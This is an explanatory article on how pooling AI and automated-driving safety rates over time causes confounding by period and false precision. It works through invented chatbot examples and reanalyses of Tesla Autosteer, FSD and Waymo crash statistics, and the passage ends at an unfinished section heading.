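# Pooling AI safety rates over deployment time: confounding by period and false precision

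## How pooling over time distorts a safety rate

The safety rate of a deployed AI system is the number of unsafe events divided by exposure, the amount of use in which such an event could have happened. Exposure may be miles, chats, patient visits or weeks of use by one person, so a safety rate may be crashes per million miles or harmful replies per million chats. Companies publish these rates to show how safe a product is. Regulators and researchers use them to compare versions of a system, or to compare a system with people who do the same work.

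Unsafe events are rare in most of these systems, so a single week seldom contains enough of them for a firm estimate. Analysts therefore pool the data, adding up events and exposure from many weeks, months or years and treating the total as one sample. During that time, the users, seasons and operating conditions change, and the developer updates the software.

Pooling safety data from periods that differ can cause bias and false precision. The bias, called confounding by period, can make two versions of a system appear to differ in safety only because people used them at different times. False precision occurs when the margin of error around the pooled rate is too small because its formula ignores variation between periods. Either problem can occur without the other, and they need different remedies.

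### The usual margin of error

Take a chatbot that gave 600 harmful replies in 1,200,000 chats. Its safety rate is 0.05%, or 500 failures per million chats. A second run of the same length would give a slightly different count by chance alone, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. If every chat fails with the same probability p, independently of all the others, the standard error of the rate over n chats is

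SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this binomial formula for language-model tests that mark each answer as right or wrong. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If the same process ran many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. For the chatbot, the standard error is 0.0020%, and the interval runs from 0.046% to 0.054%.

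When exposure is measured in miles or years rather than separate trials, analysts use the Poisson distribution, which describes the count of events that happen independently at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so a count of 600 has a standard error of √600, or 24.5 events. The standard error of the rate is √events divided by exposure. Drug safety research uses the same formula. *Evaluating the impact of atezolizumab on febrile neutropenia occurrence*, a study of a side effect in lung cancer patients, used it to compute intervals per person-year. For rare events, the binomial and Poisson formulas give almost the same answer because 1 − p is close to 1.

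Both formulas assume that events are independent and occur at a constant rate, and deployment can violate both assumptions. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards can spread through an online forum in an afternoon and cause hundreds of related failures. A holiday, a news event or an update can shift the rate for everyone. Neither formula accounts for the length of the period, so a million chats on one Tuesday get the same margin of error as a million spread over a year, although we can learn very little about the year from one day.

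### A version that looks worse because it came later

Companies usually give a new version to a small share of users first, check for serious problems, and then raise the share. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), who worked at LinkedIn, write in *SQR* that most online experiments go through such a ramp-up until the new version has all the traffic.

In this invented example, a developer does this with a chatbot over two months, with a million chats in each. Users send harder requests in the second month than in the first, and both versions fail more often.

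| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet month | 450 failures in 900,000 chats (0.050%) | 40 in 100,000 (0.040%) |
| Hard month | 200 in 100,000 (0.200%) | 1,620 in 900,000 (0.180%) |
| Both months pooled | 650 in 1,000,000 (0.065%) | 1,660 in 1,000,000 (0.166%) |

The new version has the lower rate in each month, but its pooled rate is 2.6 times as high as the old version's. An analyst who saw only the pooled row would probably test whether chance could explain the gap. The two versions have equal exposure, so the test can use the counts. The difference is 1,010 failures, and its standard error would be about √(650 + 1,660), or 48, if the versions were equally safe. Dividing the difference by the standard error gives z = 21, far beyond the conventional significance threshold of 1.96. This rules out chance, but it would still be wrong to conclude that the new version is less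 safe.

The reversal comes from the weights. Each pooled rate is an average of two monthly rates, weighted by the share of that version's chats that fell in each month:

Old version: 0.9 × 0.050% + 0.1 × 0.200% = 0.065%
New version: 0.1 × 0.040% + 0.9 × 0.180% = 0.166%

The old version handled 90% of its traffic in the quiet month and the new version 90% in the hard one, so the pooled comparison mostly compares the months. More data of the same kind would make the problem worse, because the standard error would shrink while the bias stayed the same size. With ten times the traffic in every cell of the table, z would rise to 66.

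Such a reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every subgroup changes direction in the total. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Crook, Frasca and colleagues, 2009) describes it in online experiments at Microsoft. Releasing a new version gradually protects most customers if the version is faulty, but Crook and colleagues found that a gradual release also makes it easy to choose the worse version.

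This distortion can also arise without a planned rollout, when software decides how to divide the traffic. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by Amazon employees, describes a case from marketing. An algorithm compared two messages, A and B, and sent more traffic to whichever seemed more likely to have the higher average so far. After the eighth day most of the traffic went to A, even though B had the higher daily rate on most days. The algorithm relied on running averages, which mixed good and bad days in different proportions for the two messages, and each decision based on those averages skewed the proportions further.

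Random assignment does not prevent this distortion. Even if a lottery had decided which version each user got in the invented rollout, making the two groups alike within each month, the pooled rates would still have been distorted because the share of users on each version changed between months. *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020), on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, showed this by simulating two million visitors to a fantasy football site over one week. Frequent visitors tended to arrive early and did better with a new page, while infrequent visitors did better with the current one. With 10% of visitors assigned to the new page all week, the current page did better in the totals and was the right choice. When the experimenter raised the share to 50% halfway through, the new page did better in the totals, and the experimenter deployed it even though it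 was inferior.

### Comparing the versions within each month

The remedy is a stratified comparison, which compares the two versions within each period, when they faced the same conditions, and then averages the results. The standard tool for rates is the Mantel-Haenszel rate ratio, which epidemiologists use to keep age differences from distorting a comparison. *Residential Proximity to High-Voltage Power Lines and Risk of Childhood Hematological Malignancies*, for example, applied it to age groups. Here the groups are months instead.

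For one month, let A₁ be the failures of the new version and T₁ its chats, let A₀ and T₀ be the same quantities for the old version, and let T be the month's total, T₀ + T₁. If the new version fails R times as often as the old, then apart from chance

A₁ / T₁ = R × A₀ / T₀

Multiplying both sides by T₁T₀/T turns this into

A₁T₀ / T = R × A₀T₁ / T

The multiplier is large when both versions had plenty of exposure in the month and small when either had little, so a month counts for more when it allows a better comparison. Adding up the months and solving for R gives the Mantel-Haenszel ratio:

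R = Σ(A₁T₀ / T) / Σ(A₀T₁ / T)

In the quiet month, the upper term is 40 × 900,000 / 1,000,000 = 36 and the lower term is 450 × 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 45. In the hard month, they are 162 and 180. The ratio is (36 + 162) / (45 + 180) = 198 / 225 = 0.88, which lies between the two monthly ratios, 0.80 and 0.90, as an average of them should. The new version's failure rate is about 12% lower, whereas in the pooled figures it is 155% higher.

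The margin of error comes from the variance of the ratio's logarithm. With M for all the failures in a month, under both versions together, the formula is

Var(ln R) = Σ(M T₁T₀ / T²) / [ Σ(A₁T₀ / T) × Σ(A₀T₁ / T) ]

The variance is 207.9 / (198 × 225) = 0.0047, which gives a standard error of 0.068 and a 95% interval for R of 0.77 to 1.01. The data no longer appear to prove that the new version is more dangerous. It is probably safer, but this is not certain because the interval just includes R = 1, which would mean the two versions are equally safe.

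That interval is wide for two million chats because the cautious rollout split the traffic unevenly, which reduces precision even when the analysis is right. The comparison in the quiet month depends on only 40 failures of the new version, and the one in the hard month on 200 failures of the old. If the developer had divided the traffic evenly in both months, with the same underlying rates, the ratio would still have been 0.88, but the interval would have run from 0.81 to 0.95.

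Fiez and colleagues use a second method, which some readers may find easier to explain. They estimate how many failures each version would have had if it had received all the traffic, by dividing each period's count by the version's share of traffic in that period. The old version would have had 450 / 0.9 + 200 / 0.1 = 2,500 failures, and the new one 40 / 0.1 + 1,620 / 0.9 = 2,200. The ratio is again 0.88. The two methods agree exactly here because the figures are symmetrical, but they weight periods differently and usually give slightly different answers. Dividing by a very small share also makes the estimate unstable. Standardisation, which reweights one group's rates to the mix of another, applies similar reasoning to differences in place or type of use.

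A single ratio makes the most sense if the versions differ by about the same factor in every period. SAS's *The STDRATE Procedure*, the manual for a widely used statistics program, states this assumption as a requirement that the effect be homogeneous across strata. Ratios of 0.80 and 0.90 are close enough. The assumption fails for the simulated football site, where the new page was better for some visitors and worse for others. One can still compute an average there, but it depends on how much weight each kind of visitor gets. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog recommends a weighted average over the periods in which the shares stayed constant, so that the result describes all the visitors and not just those whom the ramp-up happened to place in each group.

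The periods need to be no longer than the intervals between changes in the versions' shares. If the developer had raised the new version's share every Monday, monthly strata would still mix weeks with different shares, and some of the bias would remain.

The marketing experiments of Fiez and colleagues provide evidence that within-period comparisons work well in practice. When they split traffic evenly at random, every message's daily rate drifted, sometimes in trends or cycles, and no single pattern held across experiments. The gaps between messages were steadier than the rates themselves. Safety data may not behave like advertising data, but in both, a difficult day plausibly makes every version perform worse.

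If the two versions never ran during the same period, no formula can separate the effect of the software from the effect of changing conditions. If the developer had withdrawn the old version on the last day of the quiet month, T₁ would be zero in the quiet month and T₀ would be zero in the hard one. Every term in the Mantel-Haenszel ratio would then be zero, leaving 0 / 0. Anyone who draws a conclusion from a plain before-and-after comparison therefore needs outside evidence about how conditions changed.

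### Twelve weeks that vary too much

False precision needs no second version. Suppose the chatbot with 600 failures in 1,200,000 chats ran for twelve weeks, with 100,000 chats in each, and that the weekly failures were these (again invented):

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 30 | 34 | 38 | 36 | 45 | 42 | 50 | 58 | 61 | 70 | 66 | 70 |

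The developer has promised to keep the failure rate at or below 0.045%, which allows 540 failures over twelve weeks. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, the standard error of the count would be √540, or 23.2. The observed count is 60 above the limit, so z = 60 / 23.2 = 2.58. An excess or shortfall that large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred, so the pooled test indicates a clear breach.

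The weekly counts, however, do not look like the output of a constant rate. Their mean is 50, so under the Poisson assumption their variance should also be about 50. The squared deviations from the mean add up to 2,326, and division by 11, one less than the number of weeks, gives an observed variance of 211. The ratio of observed to expected variance is the dispersion factor:

211 / 50 = 4.2

A constant rate with independent failures gives a factor near 1. Over twelve weeks, the factor would exceed 2.8 by chance only about once in a thousand times. Data with a factor clearly above 1 are called overdispersed, and the simplest correction is to multiply the standard error by the factor's square root, here 2.06. The z-score then falls from 2.58 to about 1.25, well short of significance. The 95% interval for the rate widens from 0.046–0.054% to 0.042–0.058%, which includes the limit of 0.045%.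 More elaborate methods, such as negative binomial models, include the extra variation in the distribution itself.

The pooled interval, with its z of 2.58, is correct if the question is whether the average rate in those particular twelve weeks was above the limit, and if failures within each week were independent. This is because independent Poisson counts add up to a Poisson count even when each week has its own rate. An auditor deciding whether the developer kept a promise for that quarter may be asking this question. The correction matters when the twelve weeks are used to estimate something broader, such as the system's general level of safety, its safety in the coming quarter, or its safety when others use it. Published safety rates are nearly always used this way, and the variation between weeks is then part of the uncertainty.

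### Why large samples suffer most

The same inflation has another form, which shows how little it takes to produce it. Failures in the same week resemble each other slightly, since they share the same users, news and software. Let ρ be the correlation between two chats in the same week and m the number of chats per week. The variance of the pooled rate is then larger than the binomial formula gives, by the factor

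design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a test of cultural values in language models, trace the expression to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Economists call it the Moulton factor. Its second term grows with group size, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) stress in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, so ignoring even a very small correlation can cause serious errors when groups are large.

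With weekly groups of equal size, the design effect and the dispersion factor measure the same thing, so the factor of 4.2 in the invented data, with 100,000 chats per week, implies a correlation ρ of about 0.00003. Nobody would notice a correlation that small by inspecting chats. In a pilot with 1,000 chats a week, it would raise the variance by only 3%, and any check for overdispersion would find none. At 100,000 a week, it more than quadruples the variance, so the 1,200,000 chats carry as much information about the underlying rate as about 284,000 independent ones.

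Adding traffic within the same weeks barely reduces the standard error. As m grows, the binomial part of the variance shrinks towards zero, but the part due to differences between weeks stays. With unlimited chats in each of the same twelve weeks, the standard error would fall only from 0.0042% to 0.0037%, and reducing it further would require more weeks. This is one reason a rate from a billion miles or chats can deserve less confidence than the sample size suggests.

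Miller recommends a way to let the data supply the correction without estimating ρ first. He wrote for people who test language models on sets of questions, where several questions may concern one passage of text. Each such group is a cluster. His clustered standard error starts from the ordinary one and adds the products of deviations for every pair of answers in the same cluster:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) )

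Here s_ic is the score of answer i in cluster c, s̄ is the mean score and n is the number of answers. If answers within a cluster are unrelated, the products cancel on average, leaving the ordinary standard error. If they are perfectly alike, each cluster counts as one observation. In Miller's calculations with Anthropic models, the clustered standard error was 1.1 times the ordinary one on RACE-H, a reading test, and 1.9 times on MGSM, which has the same school math problems in many languages. It was 3 times the ordinary one on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages.

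For a deployed chatbot, weeks can play the part of passages. A score is 1 for a failed chat and 0 otherwise, and all the pairs in one week, taken together with the squares already in SE², add up to the square of that week's total deviation from the mean. Because the weeks are of equal size, the long formula reduces to

SE_clustered = √2,326 / 1,200,000 = 0.0040%

The z-score against the 0.045% limit is then 0.005 / 0.0040, again about 1.25. The small difference from the dispersion method comes from dividing by 12 weeks instead of 11.

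This problem affects comparisons between two versions in the same weeks less, because anything that raises failures for both partly cancels in the difference. Miller makes the same argument for two models that answer the same questions. In his worked example, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores reduces the variance of the difference by a third.

### Few weeks, and each resembles the last

The justification for clustered standard errors requires a large number of clusters, and twelve is not large. *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2015), a standard reference in economics, states this condition at the start. With few clusters, the formula tends to underestimate the variation between them, so tests produce too many false positives and confidence intervals miss the true value too often. Didenko and colleagues cite a usual minimum of about 50 clusters.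 They write that with 11 to 20, a test designed for a 5% false-positive rate has an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

A partial remedy is to replace 1.96 with 2.20, the value from Student's t distribution for twelve observations, which widens the chatbot's interval to 0.041–0.059%. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend adding a wild cluster bootstrap in most cases, which rebuilds the data thousands of times with randomly altered deviations for whole clusters. Splitting the twelve weeks into 84 days is a poor way to get more clusters, because the method requires clusters that are independent of each other and neighbouring days have even more in common than neighbouring weeks.

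In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) use simulations to show that the usual intervals contain the true rate too rarely when data are scarce. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the factor of 1.96.) They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 artificial test results from each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. When they put the questions in clusters, both the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered one contained the true rate too rarely in small samples. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave every cluster its own success rate had the right coverage throughout. That model matched the process that generated the data, which can't be guaranteed in a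 real deployment.

Their success rates ranged evenly from 0 to 1, so the 92.5% does not apply to a failure rate of 0.05%. For rare events, the number of failures matters more than the number of chats, and 600 failures are plenty for the binomial formula. But if a system has no failures in 100 chats, the formula gives a standard error of zero and so an interval of zero width, as if safety were certain. The Wilson interval, one of the two alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent data, runs from 0 to 3.7% here.

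The dispersion factor and the clustered formula both ignore the order of the weeks, so neither can detect autocorrelation, the tendency of each week's count to resemble the one before it. Here the counts climb over the twelve weeks. To measure the autocorrelation between neighbouring weeks, one multiplies each week's deviation from the mean by the next week's, adds up the eleven products, and divides by the sum of squared deviations. The result is 1,738 / 2,326, or about 0.75, where 0 means no relation. Twelve weeks are too few to estimate this figure precisely, but the true value is unlikely to be near zero. Because neighbouring weeks share much of their information, the twelve weeks are worth fewer than twelve independent observations, and even the widened interval is too narrow. Corrections for autocorrelation exist, but they also need a longer series to work reliably.

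The main feature of these data is that the failure rate rose, which an even wider interval would not show. The rate was 0.0375% in the first six weeks and 0.0625% in the last six. It exceeded the limit of 0.045% in none of the first six weeks and in each of the last six. A straight line that rises by about four failures each week accounts for 95% of the variation between weeks. The average of 0.05% matches only week 7. If the rise continues, a person who starts using the chatbot in week 13 would face a rate near 0.076%, above the upper end of every interval computed here.

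## Tesla crash rates before and after Autosteer

One of the first official safety claims for automated driving came from a before-and-after comparison. Autosteer is the part of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, that keeps the car in its lane while the driver supervises. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot in Florida in May 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined the system. The agency reported in January 2017 that the rate of airbag-deployment crashes had fallen by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

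The comparison covered 43,781 cars and included all their miles after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on. This was sensible because drivers tend to use such systems on easy roads, so counting only those miles would have made Autosteer look safer than it was. But NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the mileage, so nobody else could check the rates or compute a margin of error. Quality Control Systems Corp., a Maryland firm, requested the data, sued when it didn't get them, and received them in November 2018. It published its findings in *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

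NHTSA's spreadsheet had 86 airbag crashes in 64.8 million miles before Autosteer and 192 in 235.9 million miles after it. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 0.61, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.79 by the usual Poisson formula. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but the mileage figures were faulty.

### Crashes counted without their miles

NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's mileage when Autosteer was installed. Tesla instead supplied the last odometer reading before installation and the first one after it, and for many cars one or both were missing. Quality Control Systems Corp. sorted the cars by what Tesla had recorded:

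| Mileage at installation | Cars | Airbag crashes and miles before | Airbag crashes and miles after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million | 64 in 52.8 million |
| Somewhere between two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million | 45 in 63.2 million |
| Only a later reading | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million |
| No reading | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million |

The remaining 135 cars had other gaps and hardly affect the totals.

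NHTSA entered zero miles before Autosteer for the 14,260 cars with only a later mileage reading, although it counted 15 crashes in that period. It seems to have assumed that the cars with no reading left the factory with Autosteer, but three of them had crashes before installation. In all, 18 of the 86 crashes before installation had no matching miles, which raised the crash rate for that period. Excluding both groups of cars leaves 68 crashes in 64.7 million miles before installation and 109 in 116.1 million miles after it. The drop in the crash rate then shrinks from 39% to 11%, with a 95% interval from a 34% drop to a 21% rise.

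For the 8,881 cars with two different mileage readings, even that comparison leaves out everything driven between the readings, a distance 2.6 times the earlier mileage NHTSA counted for these cars. The omission made both crash rates too high, but it inflated the earlier rate more because that rate was based on fewer counted miles. The data show only that the change in this group's crash rate lies between a 61% rise, if all the missing miles came before installation, and a 77% fall, if they all came after it.

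### The cars with complete mileage

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row have complete mileage on both sides. Their rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, a ratio of 1.59. The standard error of the logarithm of a ratio of two Poisson rates depends only on the crash counts:

SE(ln R) = √(1/32 + 1/64) = 0.217

The 95% interval for the ratio is therefore 1.04 to 2.43. It barely excludes 1, and any extra variation between periods would widen it.

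Quality Control Systems Corp. also fitted a logistic regression, which estimated that the odds of an airbag crash were 2.4 times as high after Autosteer was installed. The simple ratio of crash rates deserves more weight because the regression unexpectedly found fewer crashes among cars that covered more miles. The firm suggested that crashes might have taken cars off the road for repairs, or that even these mileage data might be inaccurate.

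These cars are also a poor sample of the fleet. They make up 13% of the cars but 65% of the counted miles before Autosteer. After installation they had 1.21 airbag crashes per million miles, while the other cars had about 0.70, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Their drivers, roads or record-keeping must have differed, and there is no public explanation of why Tesla had exact readings for them. The reanalysis removes the support for a 40% fall, but it is weak evidence that Autosteer made Teslas in general more dangerous. NHTSA was calling its own comparison "cursory" by May 2018, according to a press report that the firm cites.

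### What complete mileage would leave open

Even with perfect odometer readings, the two periods would have differed in more than Autosteer. In the later period, every car was older, its tyres and brakes were more worn, and its driver had had more time to get used to it. Some cars had probably changed hands, so comparing the same car before and after Autosteer could mean comparing different drivers.

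The periods before and after Autosteer also differed in their mix of seasons. NHTSA's data ended in July 2016, so a car that received Autosteer in October 2015 would have had a whole winter but almost no summer in its record with Autosteer.

Tesla also switched on forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking before it released Autosteer, so some of the miles driven before Autosteer lacked these features, while all the later miles had them. Any crashes the features prevented would have counted in Autosteer's favour.

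The study was also biased against Autosteer because it included only cars that eventually received it. A car wrecked before the release could not contribute its crash to the earlier period. Of the 86 cars with an earlier airbag crash, 83 were still in use after installation, which suggests that the data omit many of the worst early crashes.

Quality Control Systems Corp. pointed out that NHTSA could have requested data on the same models without Autopilot. Those cars would have been a concurrent comparison group, driven through the same winters and aging over the same period, although their owners might have differed from those who bought Autopilot.

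### A crash rate that rises every winter

Tesla began to publish crash rates by quarter in 2018. The reports gave average miles per crash with and without Autopilot, but not the crash counts or total miles. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, converted them into crashes per 100 million miles. These are the rates for driving without Autopilot:

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
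|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 80.6 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 67.6 |
| 2020 | 69.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 | 79.4 |
| 2021 | 101.6 | 73.5 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| 2022 | 82.6 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 71.4 |

In all four years, the crash rate fell from winter to summer and rose again in autumn. It fell by 38% between the first and third quarters of 2021, about as much as the drop NHTSA had linked to Autosteer.

A rise in miles per crash does not necessarily mean that Autopilot became safer. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot safety improves in newest Vehicle Safety Report* covered the third quarter of 2022, when miles per crash with Autopilot rose from 5.10 million to 6.26 million. Miles per crash without Autopilot also rose that quarter. The Autopilot figure fell to 4.85 million in the next quarter, according to Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*.

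To account for seasonal variation, Tesla advised readers, in a note quoted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Accident Data Reveals Fewer Crashes In Q4 2021 Than Q4 2020* (2022), to compare each quarter with the same quarter of earlier years. This removes seasonal effects that recur every year, but each comparison uses only two quarters, so one unusual winter can distort it. The crash rate in the first quarter of 2021 was 47% higher than in the first quarter of 2020, and most of that increase had disappeared a year later.

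A regression with seasonal terms uses all the quarters together. For quarter number t, a common form is

ln(expected crashes) = ln(miles) + a + bt + s + cx

Here a sets the general level and b is the trend per quarter. The seasonal term s has one value for each quarter of the year, with one of them fixed at zero as the reference. The variable x is 0 before an update and 1 after it, so e^c is the ratio of the later crash rate to the earlier one, adjusted for trend and season. The model needs several years of data to separate the effect of an update from that of the season. NHTSA's data covered less than a year after most installations, so they could not have supported this model.

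The sixteen rates in the table are enough to estimate the seasonal effect and the trend. The estimate leaves out c and weights every quarter equally because Tesla did not publish the miles. The estimated rate is 37% higher in the first quarter than in the third. It rises by 0.4% a year (95% interval −5% to +6%), so these data show no clear change in the safety of driving without Autopilot.

Seasonal terms work less well when winter affects the two groups differently. Teslarati's *Tesla posts Q4 2024 vehicle safety report* lists one crash per 7.63 million miles with Autopilot in the first quarter of 2024 and one per 955,000 miles without it, a ratio of 8. In the second quarter the ratio was 4.7. A likely explanation is that drivers take over when it snows, so the most dangerous miles are counted as miles without Autopilot. It is possible, but less likely, that Autopilot copes unusually well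 with winter.

### Road types and revised records

Road type causes a larger distortion of the same kind. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, to estimate where people used Autopilot. About 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles that Tesla owners drove with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. In a separate national study, drivers crashed 2.01 times as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

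He then standardised both groups to the national mix of 28% freeway miles. In the first quarter of 2021, Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. If r is its rate on freeways, then

23.9 = r × (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01)

This gives r = 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 elsewhere. With the national mix, the rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6. The same steps barely change the rate with only active safety features, from 48.8 to 49.5. Averaged over eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's advantage from 43% to 10%, and in two of those quarters Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate.

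The result depends heavily on the factor of 2.01, which came from other makes of car in 2012 to 2014. Tesla later published a better match in *Article 39*, a web page supporting its application for exemptions from European rules. In 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 3.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile off the highway as on it. Using 3.5 in Goodall's formula would make Autopilot's average rate about a third higher than the other group's. This estimate is not reliable either, because Goodall counted any road with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour or more as a freeway, while Tesla's highway category is narrower. Still, it shows that the published totals could not establish which way of driving was safer.

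Goodall also found that Tesla had revised its earlier reports in January 2023. Tesla said it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. The revision lowered Autopilot's reported crash rate by 11% in one quarter and raised it by 13% in another. Tesla also merged its two categories of driving without Autopilot, with and without active safety features. For the second quarter of 2020, the merged rate could be an average of the two old rates only if 86% of the miles without Autopilot were driven without active safety features. That is hard to believe, since automatic emergency braking turns on at the start of every drive and surveys find that most drivers leave such features on.

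### Tesla's safety report in 2026

In November 2025 Tesla replaced Autopilot in its headline figures with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets under the driver's supervision. Tesla now reports highways separately from other roads and counts a crash against FSD if it was active at any time in the five seconds before impact. The figures are rolling 12-month totals, according to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*.

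Even over a full 12 months, two groups can divide their miles differently among the seasons. The quarterly data that Tesla gave to European regulators can be used to check for this on highways from January to October 2024. Manual drivers with active safety features had 0.31 airbag crashes per million miles in the first quarter and fewer than 0.20 in each later one. They drove 27% of their miles in the first quarter, compared with only 9% for FSD, because FSD use was still growing. The pooled rate for FSD was 0.47 times the manual rate, while a Mantel-Haenszel comparison within quarters gives 0.52, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.75. Confounding by period therefore slightly exaggerated FSD's advantage. In the 2025 data, both methods give 0.55.

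Across the four road types in 2025, FSD had 40% to 69% fewer airbag crashes per mile than manual driving with active safety features. Tesla tested daily counts for overdispersion and used a wider interval on highways, where the dispersion factor for manual driving was 3.7. This is much stronger evidence than the Autosteer comparison because it compares similar cars over the same months and separates road types. But Tesla acknowledges that it could not control for weather, traffic, time of day or driving difficulty, and that these factors may affect when drivers choose to use FSD. It describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

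Tesla's better-known claim, that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions, relies on a weaker benchmark. Tesla counts a collision as major only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys. To estimate the US average, it divided national mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla argues that this federal sample is the closest match to its own definition, but many tow-away crashes are too mild to deploy a restraint. When Marco Benedetti of the University of Michigan compared airbag crashes in both groups for Reuters (2026), Tesla's earlier claim of a tenfold advantage, which included Autopilot, shrank to about threefold.

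Even the threefold figure compares Teslas averaging 4.1 years old with a national fleet averaging 12.8, and Reuters reported that newer cars of almost all makes have features that prevent crashes. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman (2025) calculated that FSD's advantage falls to 1.8 times when the benchmark is Teslas with active safety features. He doubts that figure too, partly because a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. The five-second limit may also miss some crashes, since federal rules require companies to report those that happen up to 30 seconds after a driver-assistance system switches off.

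Outsiders still cannot calculate the crash rate from official data, because NHTSA collects crash reports but does not require mileage. AutoGuide's *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes* (2026) counted 826 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in the first six months of 2026, compared with 1,043 in all of 2025. FSD use was also growing, to more than 20 million miles a day early in the year, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) in June, two US senators asked NHTSA to require data on mileage, road types and operating conditions.

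## Waymo crash rates against human drivers, 2019 to 2026

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel. It publishes the miles its cars drive in each city and a list of crashes that outsiders can match to federal reports, so its safety rate is much easier to check than Tesla's. Its main comparison with human drivers pools all data since September 2020.

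In its latest release, which covers driving through June 2026, Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark is 3.77, so Waymo's rate is 82% lower. Waymo's cars were in 183 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance. A crash counts if it hurt anyone, inside or outside the Waymo car, regardless of fault.

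### How Waymo computes its intervals

Waymo uses an exact Poisson interval for the crash rate. The lower limit is the rate at which 183 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which 183 or fewer would. The method works even for very small counts, where the 1.96 rule fails. The limits are about 157 and 212 crashes, or 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles.

For the percentage reduction, Waymo puts its own crashes and the human ones together and estimates what share of them is its own. If Waymo crashes R times as often as people do, the expected share is

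p = R × T_W / (R × T_W + T_H)

where T_W and T_H are the miles driven by Waymo and by people. The Clopper-Pearson method, the binomial counterpart of the exact Poisson interval, gives limits for p, and solving the equation for R turns them into limits for the ratio. People drive billions of miles in these cities, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's own count. Waymo found in a simulation that the interval hardly changes once the benchmark includes more than 100 million miles. For injury crashes, the reduction has an interval of about 79% to 85%.

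Both methods assume independent crashes at a constant rate. They also leave out any error in the benchmark other than chance.

### Which human drivers form the benchmark

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 such crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

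The injury benchmark includes a correction for crashes not reported to police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing by the reported share, 0.68, raises the benchmark by 47%. NHTSA's estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may differ between cities.

The human data are also older than most of Waymo's miles. In its release notes, Waymo (2025) labels the benchmark files "2022" in every release up to September 2025. Waymo (2026) says in a blog post that it compares its cars with human drivers "over the same period", which does not fit a 2022 benchmark. Unless the company has since replaced the human data, it is comparing cars that drove mostly in 2025 and 2026 with people who drove in 2022. This mismatch could cause confounding by period, but probably not much. If human crash rates had fallen by 20% since 2022, Waymo's crash rate would be 78%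 lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower.

### What changed as the miles accumulated

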